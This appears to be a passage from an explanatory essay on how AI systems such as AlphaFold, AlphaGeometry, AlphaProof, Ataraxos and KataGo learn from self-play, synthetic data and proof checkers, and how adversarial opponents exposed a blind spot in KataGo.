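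$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{frames}}\,N_{\text{atoms}}}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\min(d_{ki},\,10)$$

Here $d_{ki}$ is the distance in ångströms between the predicted and measured positions of atom $i$, after lining up the two structures at amino acid $k$. The cap of 10 limits the effect of badly misplaced atoms. This error can distinguish a protein from its mirror image, while an error based only on the distances between a protein's atoms couldn't, because those distances are the same in both.

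All this is human knowledge, but of a general kind. Jumper (2024), in *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, says that after the first AlphaFold the team spent time predicting structures without evolutionary information, to work out how to build physics into the network. They still left a lot for it to learn. For example, AlphaFold 2 forms hydrogen bonds correctly, although nobody gave it a formula for scoring them. Jumper and colleagues say this mixture of built-in physics and learning let the network learn far more efficiently from the limited data in the PDB.

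### Self-distillation: training on its own predictions

AlphaFold 2 does generate some of its own training data, by *self-distillation*, which means training a model on its own earlier predictions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on measured structures from the PDB.
2. Use it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences from a large sequence database, giving it the full alignment for each.
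3. Estimate how confident the network is about each amino acid, and ignore the doubtful parts.
4. Train a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from the predictions and 25% from the PDB.

The research blog post *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2* gives the confidence score for amino acid $i$ as

$$\text{confidence}(i) = \underset{|j-i|\,\le\,128}{\text{average}}\ \Big[\sum_r q_{|i-j|}(r)\,\log\frac{q_{|i-j|}(r)}{p_{ij}(r)}\Big]$$

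The network assigns a probability, $p_{ij}(r)$, to each possible distance $r$ between $i$ and $j$. The typical probability of that distance for two amino acids $|i-j|$ places apart in the chain is $q_{|i-j|}(r)$. The sum in brackets is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ, and the score averages it over all positions within 128 places of $i$. A network with no information about a protein would predict the typical probabilities and score near zero. Training ignores any amino acid that scores below 0.5.

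A network can learn from the predictions of an earlier network of the same design because its task is harder. It is given cropped proteins and thinned-out alignments, so it has to reach the same answer from less evidence. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learns to predict the outcome of a long search, but it also had the results of its games to correct its mistakes. In AlphaFold, a mistake made with high confidence goes straight into the training data, and only the measured structures can correct it.

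Jumper and colleagues tested networks trained with and without self-distillation on 2,261 protein chains and on 87 protein domains (compact parts of proteins) from the CASP14 competition. They report that training on measured structures alone is enough for high accuracy and that self-distillation improves it considerably. They plot the gain but give no number for it in the text.

### CASP14: better than which humans?

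CASP is a blind test of structure prediction that has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have just solved or are about to solve, release only the sequences, and typically give entrants three weeks. The main score is

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within $d$ ångströms of its measured position. A prediction with 60% of these atoms within 1 Å and all of them within 2 Å would score 90.

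AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 in 2020 was 92.4, according to *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. The organisers' overview reports that 97 groups took part and that another group did better than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, concluded that the then anonymous group had either nearly solved the problem or "cheated somehow", according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

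The human-derived baseline for AlphaFold 2 was the best of the other prediction methods. The groups behind those methods had access to the same evidence, since all of AlphaFold 2's inputs were public data. The result is therefore good evidence that DeepMind's design and training made better use of the measurements than anyone else's did, but not that a system can do without the measurements.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the "human" category, which allows manual work, and intervened on a few targets. The largest effect was on a viral enzyme 2,180 amino acids long. Predicting nine of its domains separately gave an average score of 67.4, while the team's hand-assembled version scored 85.4. An improved automatic version later scored 86.5.

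AlphaFold 2 was both trained on and scored against experimentally measured structures, which makes it difficult for it to beat experiment on this test. The organisers treat a score above 90 as competitive with experiment, because measurements contain errors too, and about two thirds of the targets reached it. For one target, the best predictions fitted the raw laboratory data better than the laboratory's own structure did, though showing this still required measured data. AlphaFold 2 surpassed human methods of prediction, but everything it learned about real structures came from human measurements.

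### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. Like many newer systems, it learns from far more predicted structures than AlphaFold 2 did. *SimpleFold* (2025) uses a simpler network, *SeedFold* (2025) tests the effect of larger models and datasets, and *TerraBind* (2026) predicts how strongly drugs bind to proteins.

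| System | Measured structures | Predicted structures | Source of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Up to 170,000 | 356,000 | An earlier AlphaFold 2 |
| AlphaFold 3 | About 150,000 | About 41 million | Mostly AlphaFold 2 |
| *SimpleFold* | About 160,000 | About 1.8 million (more for the largest model) | Public databases of predictions |
| *SeedFold* | 180,540 | 26.4 million | AlphaFold 2 |
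| *TerraBind* | 167,588 | 981,000 | AlphaFold 2 and Boltz-1x |

One reason for the growth is that AlphaFold 3 dropped much of the geometry built into its predecessor. *SeedFold* points out that more general networks need a lot of data to generalise well. When its developers removed the predicted structures partway through a training run, accuracy within proteins fell at once, according to *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*. But the developers of Boltz-1, another open system, finished its training on measured structures alone.

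The counts in the table exaggerate how much these systems rely on predictions. Over 99% of *SeedFold*'s structures are predicted, but half of its training examples come from the PDB, so a measured structure is used, on average, about 146 times as often as a predicted one. The blog post's figure of 97% synthetic data for OpenFold3, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 3, is also a share of structures, not training examples.

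It's also debatable how much new information 26 million predictions contain. They include real sequences from soil, oceans and guts that the PDB lacks, but the shapes come from AlphaFold 2, which learned from the PDB. *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) finds that predicted structures have their own patterns, which other models readily learn but may not quite match those of real proteins.

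AlphaFold 3 learns to estimate its own errors only from measured structures, because the errors in a predicted structure are unknown. Its developers also used predicted structures to correct one fault. AlphaFold 3 tended to predict compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape, whereas an older version, AlphaFold-Multimer, showed them as loose ribbons. Training AlphaFold 3 on the older version's predictions reduced this tendency.

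### Where thin data still hurts

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues reran the model on the CASP14 proteins without one or both of two large sequence databases. Removing either one lowered the average GDT accuracy score by less than a point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points, presumably because those proteins had few relatives in the remaining databases.

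Binding is another weakness. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, reported in February 2026 that its newer system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how proteins bind to small molecules unlike those in the training data. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, August 2026) reports that John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, doesn't consider binding and changes of shape fully solved, though he said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction.

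Proteins that change shape give the clearest test of how much AlphaFold 2 depends on the structures in its training data. Bryant and Noé retrained its network as CFold, leaving out proteins' alternative shapes. The review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that CFold predicted 57% of these shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate. CFold consistently failed on fold-switching proteins, which rearrange much more drastically. AlphaFold 2 had predicted some of those shapes, and Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, attribute such successes to its training set.

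## AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof: making training data for formal mathematics

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, one the computer can read, whereas no short program can check a predicted protein structure. Mathematicians rarely write proofs this way, so human-written formal proofs are scarce. DeepMind built two systems that get around this shortage. AlphaGeometry learned from theorems generated by a program, while AlphaProof learned from its own attempts to prove or disprove millions of statements. In 2024 they jointly reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students.

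### A proof checker in place of the rules of Go

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user states a theorem and then applies *tactics*, small programs that each change what is left to prove. In a proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P", one tactic turns "P and Q" into an assumption, and another splits the goal into Q and P, which each follow from the assumption. Lean assembles the tactics into a complete logical argument, and its core program, the kernel, checks that it is valid.

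Lean gives a learning program much of what the rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero. It checks whether each proof step is valid, shows what remains to be proved and determines whether the proof is finished. But a finished game of Go always has a winner, while a failed search for a proof could mean that the statement is false or just that the proof is hard to find. A prover also needs a supply of different statements to start from, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board.

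People have written few proofs in Lean because the work is slow. A formal proof is much longer than one on paper and takes much longer to write, according to Asterisk's *Automating Math*. AlphaProof learned from human Lean proofs containing about 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of tactics, according to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. It also learned from 300 billion tokens of ordinary mathematical text and code, 60,000 times as much.

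Lean checks the statement as written, which may not be the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a Lean statement that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, with $n$ at least 3, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 0 disproves it. The checker can also be wrong, and Xena cites a bug in Lean's kernel that became known in 2026.

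### AlphaGeometry: theorems from random diagrams

The shortage was worst in geometry, because general-purpose languages such as Lean are badly suited to olympiad diagrams. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, used a simpler language made for geometry and had a program invent both the theorems and the proofs. The familiar fact that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles shows how this works:

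1. Draw some premises at random. Suppose the program draws a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and the midpoint D of BC.
2. Deduce everything that follows from them. Triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.
3. Choose one conclusion and trace back through the deductions to find the premises and steps it needs.
4. Check which points the theorem can do without. The statement about the angles at B and C doesn't mention D, so the program moves D out of the problem and into the proof.

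In the resulting training example, the problem is to prove that the two angles are equal, and the answer begins by constructing D. Adding a point like this is called an *auxiliary construction*. It is the hardest part of many geometry proofs, because a deduction engine works only with the points it has, and there are infinitely many points to choose from. By working backwards, the program gets a useful construction without having to search for one, much as AlphaTensor's designers made puzzles by adding up known pieces.

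The engine combines standard geometric rules with algebra on angles, ratios and distances. From $a - b = b - c$ and $d - c = a - d$, for instance, it derives $2b = a + c$ and $2d = a + c$, and therefore $b = d$.

Trinh and colleagues ran the procedure on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. Removing duplicates left 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which needed an auxiliary construction. They then trained a small language model from scratch on these proofs, without any human-written mathematics. To solve a problem, the engine deduces all it can. If it doesn't reach the goal, the model suggests a new point and the engine tries again, for up to 16 rounds.

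AlphaGeometry therefore learned by supervised learning on synthetic data. Unlike AlphaZero, it had no reward and didn't improve by learning from its own attempts.

### How much the trained network contributed

The test set consisted of 30 IMO problems set since 2000, which people had translated into the geometry language.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, the best earlier program | 10 |
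| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine, with human rules of thumb for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with auxiliary constructions | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained on 20% of the data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without extra training on auxiliary constructions | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

An average gold medallist would solve about 26. The engine accounts for more than half of AlphaGeometry's score. The network added 11 problems, compared with 4 for the human rules of thumb. Trinh and colleagues ran those rules with a similar amount of computing, so the network was clearly better than the rules within their system.

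Later work makes the neural network look less important. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found that Wu's method, which turns a diagram into polynomial equations, had been underrated. Combined with AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, it solved 21 problems without any neural network. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25, as many as AlphaGeometry, and that better rules of thumb for adding them solved 28.

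It's odd that random points did so much better than the human rules in Trinh and colleagues' test. One possible explanation is that a faster engine can try many more points. DeepMind's original engine took an average of almost 20 minutes on 25 hard problems, while its replacement took 3.4 seconds. If speed explains the difference, the network mainly saved computing time on this test and didn't find constructions that simpler methods would have missed.

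*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaGeometry2, which uses the replacement engine and was trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. The system solved 42 of 50 problems drawn from all the IMO geometry questions of 2000–2024. The original AlphaGeometry solved 27, and an average gold medallist would solve about 41. The replacement engine alone solved 16.

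Chervonyi and colleagues chose to start from random diagrams instead of problems written by people. This kept test problems out of the training data and allowed it to include theorems people might not think of. A rival system, TongGeometry, uses existing problems to guide its data generation. Both systems solved all 30 problems in the smaller test set, so this set is too easy to show which approach is better.

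AlphaGeometry2's remaining failures come mostly from limits that people built in. Of the eight problems it didn't solve, six involve concepts, such as inequalities, that its language can't express. The other two require advanced techniques, such as inversion, that its engine lacks.

### AlphaProof: from a million problems to 80 million statements

AlphaGeometry's method needs an engine that works out the consequences of random premises, and Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that building one for another field takes deep expertise. AlphaProof instead uses problems written by people and searches for the proofs itself.

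| Stage | Material | Source | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | People | – |
| Fine-tuning | 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's library | People | 10 TPU-days |
| Translation | 80 million Lean statements, from 1 million problems | A language model, from people's problems | 100,000 TPU-days |
| Reinforcement learning | Proofs and disproofs of those statements | AlphaProof | 80,000 TPU-days |

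In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton describe this as about a hundred thousand human proofs followed by a hundred million that AlphaProof generated. Hubert and colleagues instead count individual proof steps and problem statements. The two counts of human data agree if an average human proof has about three steps. But Silver and Sutton leave out the pretraining text and the million human problems, which make AlphaProof's reliance on human data look much greater.

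The translation stage, called *automatic formalisation*, used more computing power than the reinforcement learning. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and the team trained a version of Google's Gemini model on them. To get more examples, they had the model retranslate problems that already had a trusted Lean version, then used AlphaProof to try to prove that the two versions were equivalent. The training set grew to about 70,000 examples. On 50 IMO problems, the finished translator was right on its first attempt 60% of the time, but only a third of the time in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

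These error rates would be unacceptable in a tool for checking published theorems, but they do much less harm in training. A mistranslated problem is still a well-defined statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. For example, it could learn something from the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem by finding the counterexample with zeros.

### The training loop in Lean

AlphaProof's network reads the current goals and assumptions, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. A tree search like AlphaZero's then tries the tactics in Lean. The reward is −1 per tactic, which favours short proofs. If the network expects a proof to need $n$ more tactics, the search scores the position as

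$$Q = 0.99^{\,n-1}$$

A position 10 steps from the end scores 0.91, and one 100 steps away scores 0.37.

Proofs often split into parts, all of which must succeed. If one part needs 3 steps and another needs 10, AlphaProof counts the position as 10 steps from the end instead of 13, and it favours the harder part when choosing where to search. The hardest unproved part determines whether the proof succeeds, so its role is similar to that of an opponent in a game, who chooses the reply that is worst for the player.

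AlphaProof tries to disprove a statement in half of its attempts, so it can also learn from false statements. The program that assigns problems gives the most weight to new ones and those AlphaProof sometimes solves. According to Hubert and colleagues, problems AlphaProof repeatedly fails to solve get a tenth of that weight, and ones it has mastered get a thousandth. AlphaNIST's designers chose the robot's starting positions on a similar principle.

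When AlphaProof finds a proof, the network learns to predict the tactic at each step and the number of steps remaining. AlphaProof discards failed searches, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from lost games as well as won ones. Human proofs make up 10% of every training batch. Hubert and colleagues report no run without human proofs or pretraining, so it isn't clear whether AlphaProof could have learned from Lean alone. A program that suggested random text would almost never produce a valid tactic, let alone a proof.

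### Extra training on a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after its main training. Gemini, guided by 791 examples, writes variations on each problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. It then writes more variations based on the promising ones, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these and the original problem together. Hubert and colleagues call this *test-time reinforcement learning*.

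They tested it on 258 past IMO problems outside geometry and 189 from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

| Method | Computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variations | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variations | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

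The best earlier prover had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. AlphaProof was already far ahead with two TPU-minutes, so differences in computing seem unlikely to explain all of its lead.

The benefit of the variations is less certain, because the largest run with them used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search. Extending the search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a factor of 360, added about 11 percentage points on each test. If search kept gaining as much from each doubling of computing, 500 TPU-days would bring it to about 56% on the IMO problems and 53% on the Putnam ones, only slightly below the results with variations. Search may well level off before then, but a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computing.

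Results also varied a lot by subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training before the 2024 IMO problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Two mathematicians judged the four solutions and gave each full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the gold-medal threshold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

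AlphaProof used much more time than the contestants, who get two sessions of 4.5 hours. Each of its solutions took two to three days of test-time training. AlphaGeometry2 took 19 seconds once it had the translated problem.

The human translation probably made less difference than it might seem. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator correctly formalised three of the five problems, the same three that AlphaProof solved. One of the unsolved combinatorics problems was so awkward to state in Lean that the experts failed to do it on their first day.

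AlphaProof also had help finding answers. Some IMO questions ask for an answer, such as all functions with a certain property, which a solver must find before proving it correct. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers to each of these questions. In searches of up to ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof disproved 99% and 98% of the wrong answers to two of the problems it solved, but only 7% for the hardest one.

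### Provers since AlphaProof

General-purpose language models beat this result a year later. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean, under the contest's time limits.

Formal provers improved quickly too, and many no longer resemble AlphaZero. Some open-source provers replaced the tree search with a language model's own reasoning, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Harmonic's Aristotle kept the tree search but added informal reasoning, and it also reached gold-medal standard in 2025. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam.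 Numina-Lean-Agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with tools for using Lean and searching for theorems (*AI for Mathematics*, 2026).

General models did better than a specialised prover in a test on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, with Lean checking the proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9% at a similar cost. So a specialised prover no longer has a clear advantage. Training against a verifier may still matter, though, because companies also train general models on problems with checkable answers.

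Most attempts at harder open problems still fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models tried 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for their interest and difficulty, at $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none.

The shortage of formal proofs has also eased. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that getting a language model to formalise a research paper was difficult in February 2026 but far easier by November. One of Taylor's collaborators, who had never used Lean before March, has since produced several million lines of it with AI. Mathlib, which people have built and carefully checked over years, has just over two million. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers.

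### The human material that remains

AlphaGeometry shows that pretraining on human text isn't always necessary. Chervonyi and colleagues compared models trained only on synthetic geometry with models first pretrained on human mathematics. The two learned slightly different skills, and together they solved more problems. But geometry is a favourable case, because a fixed set of rules covers so much of it.

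Even AlphaGeometry's random diagrams contain human ideas. The program builds them from a list of constructions that includes some people had singled out as useful, such as the centroid of a triangle. Trinh and colleagues credit that list for the program's rediscovery of some well-known theorems.

AlphaProof also depends on people for its problems. The translator and the variation generator multiply them, but both start from questions that someone thought worth asking. Choosing and stating a question can itself be difficult. Aristotle's first proof of Erdős problem 728, in January 2026, answered one reading of the question, but according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it wasn't clear whether that reading was the intended one. A second proof two days later settled the matter.

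Humans also supply the definitions. AlphaProof works with the concepts in Mathlib, plus about 100 elementary theorems and some extra definitions and tactics that DeepMind added. Hubert and colleagues say that research mathematics would require it to build new theory.

AI systems have begun to write definitions too, which makes their results harder to judge. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine the theorem's meaning, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

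## Tests against unfamiliar opponents, partners and exact solutions

A proof checker applies the same standard no matter who wrote the proof, but how well a game strategy does depends on who else is playing, and a self-taught program has mostly played itself. In two-player zero-sum games, theory gives good reason to expect the program's skill to carry over to unfamiliar opponents. That reason doesn't apply to games with partners or with three or more players.

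### What an equilibrium guarantees

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's average result when the two players use strategies $x$ and $y$. For any finite two-player zero-sum game, John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

A strategy that achieves the maximum on the left gets at least $v$ on average against every possible opponent. If the players take turns going first, the advantage of either seat cancels out, so a player with an equilibrium strategy for both seats can't lose on average to anyone. The player doesn't need to know who the opponent is or have seen any of their games.

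In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time. Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. That gain is the program's *exploitability*, the most that an ideal opponent could win from it per round, on average. The equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average to any opponent, but it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

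A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but it doesn't matter which one a program finds. If two programs that had learned different equilibria played each other, the expected result would still be the game's value $v$.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. In one of them, fictitious play, each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. Real training only approximates these methods, because nobody can compute a best reply in Go. Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies, the problem that AlphaStar's league was meant to solve, and a neural network gets practice only in the positions that its training games reach.

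Cooperation is even harder. Two cyclists who meet on a narrow path, for example, pass safely only if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right.

| | Other cyclist goes left | Other cyclist goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes left** | 1 each | 0 each |
| **Goes right** | 0 each | 1 each |

If a program plays both cyclists and goes left with probability $p$, its average score is

$$J(p) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

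The slope of this function is $2(2p-1)$, so training pushes a program that starts at $p = 0.51$ towards always going left, and one that starts at $p = 0.49$ towards always going right. Both end up scoring a perfect 1 in self-play, but they score 0 when they meet each other on the same path.

If a program learns through self-play to swerve left, it will crash into every cyclist in a town where everyone swerves right. More self-play can't fix this, because the program already scores perfectly when paired with itself. Watching a single local cyclist would have been enough to prevent the crashes.

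The guarantee also fails in zero-sum games with three players. In one such game, each player picks heads or tails, and the odd one out, if there is one, gives 1 point to each of the others. Everyone picking heads is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone loses 2 points. But if two players secretly agree to pick the same random side, the third player loses 2 points half the time with either choice.

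### Stratego: winning with hidden pieces

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, but because cards are hidden, a player has to bluff at the right rate. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at two-player Texas hold'em in 2017. It relied on counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays itself repeatedly and shifts probability towards actions that would have done better.

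Poker programs of this kind keep track of every hand the opponent might hold. This is feasible in Texas hold'em, where a player's two private cards have only 1,326 possible combinations. In Stratego, a board wargame in which players try to capture each other's flag, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ ways. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players at the game.

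Ataraxos learned from scratch, without human games. Over 163 million games of self-play, one network learned to arrange the pieces and another learned to move them. Unlike AlphaZero, it didn't search during training. The team tried searching, but the benefit didn't make up for the slower production of games.

The main difficulty was keeping the learning stable. Zewe (2026) explains in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the more a player bluffs, the more the opponent expects it and the less each bluff is worth. A program that keeps switching to whatever currently works can cycle between strategies forever. Ataraxos is therefore penalized during training for moving too far from random play. The penalty is strong at first and fades as the program improves. When the team relaxed it too quickly, the program improved fast but then became predictable, which limited how much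 more it could learn and often made it easy to exploit.

Ataraxos uses search only when it plays a real game. The search requires a guess at the hidden pieces, so the team trained a third network, the *belief network*, to predict them from the game so far. For example, a piece that has crossed several squares in one move must be a Scout, and one that has never moved might be a bomb or the flag. The network fills in the hidden pieces one at a time, taking into account those it has already filled in, to produce a complete board that fits the evidence.

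Before each move, Ataraxos draws many of these boards. For each move it is considering, it plays the game forward from them, using its own move network for both sides, and averages the network's estimates of the positions it reaches. This gives every move $a$ a value $Q(a)$. It then chooses a new policy $\pi$ that makes the following as large as possible:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; 0.02\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{net}}) \;-\; 0.002\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{random}})$$

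The first term favours moves with high values. The other two use KL, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, to penalise differences from the move network's policy and from random play.

The first penalty, for leaving the network's policy, was essential. The move network alone had an Elo rating of 2,095, and search raised it to 2,218, enough to win about two thirds of games against the network alone. Without the penalty, search lowered the rating to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then finds moves that work only against the network's own quirks. The belief network mattered less. Replacing it with guesses based on random play lowered the rating from 2,218 to 2,148, and the margins of error on those two ratings overlap slightly.

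In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. The program won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that it wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned a bonus for every win or draw. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been 17 in 65,536. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

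DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, didn't use tree search because, as DeepMind (2022) explained, the method wouldn't scale to a game with so much hidden information.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Search during play | No | Yes |
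| Games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The cost figures come from Sokota and colleagues, who relied on a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long the program took to train. Even if that memory is somewhat off, the difference is huge, and cheaper chips can't explain all of it because Ataraxos also needed far fewer games. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website in 2022, but most strong players had left the site by then, and its opponents didn't know they were playing a program. The two programs have never played each other, and DeepMind told the Ataraxos team that DeepNash's code no longer works.

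Search also helped in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego. Ataraxos beat Niemeijer 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws, without using search. When it used search, it won 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though Niemeijer had already had 50 games to study how it arranged its pieces.

Self-play has also worked in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four GPUs, rewarding it only for winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. AlphaStar had needed human games to learn StarCraft II. Hidden information and real-time play can't explain that need, because Generals.io has both. StarCraft's long sequences of construction are a more likely reason.

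Niemeijer's 20 games are good evidence that Ataraxos is stronger than the best human players, but weaker evidence that it has no serious flaw. People had been playing against KataGo for years before anyone found its serious flaw.

### KataGo and the opponents trained to beat it

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attempt to find KataGo's weaknesses by training a program solely to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search resembled AlphaZero's, but it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could query that network but couldn't see its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

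The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules gave the attacker more points. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The team then blocked the trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained again.

The second attacker won all 1,048 of its test games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, which is much stronger than any human. Even with 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

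Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's network usually estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99% until very late in the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

People can use the attacker's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then played it without a computer's help. *Human games*, on the project's website, records that he won 14 of 15 games against one of the top-ranked programs on the KGS server. He also won after giving a program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make the game hopeless against any opponent. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

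At least one other AlphaZero-style program has weaknesses like KataGo's. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move.

### Why self-play missed the weakness

Rings of this kind are rare in ordinary Go, so few appear in KataGo's training games, but an opponent can deliberately create one in every game. Training reduces the average error over the positions that come up, and a rare position barely affects that average. Suppose one position in a million contains a dangerous ring, and the network rates each one as a certain win (+1) when it is really a loss (−1). The squared error for each is 4, the maximum, but this adds only 0.000004 to the average.

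A self-play opponent is also unlikely to exploit the mistake, because it uses the same network and misjudges the ring in the same way. The network learns that the stones are in danger only if a capture happens by chance.

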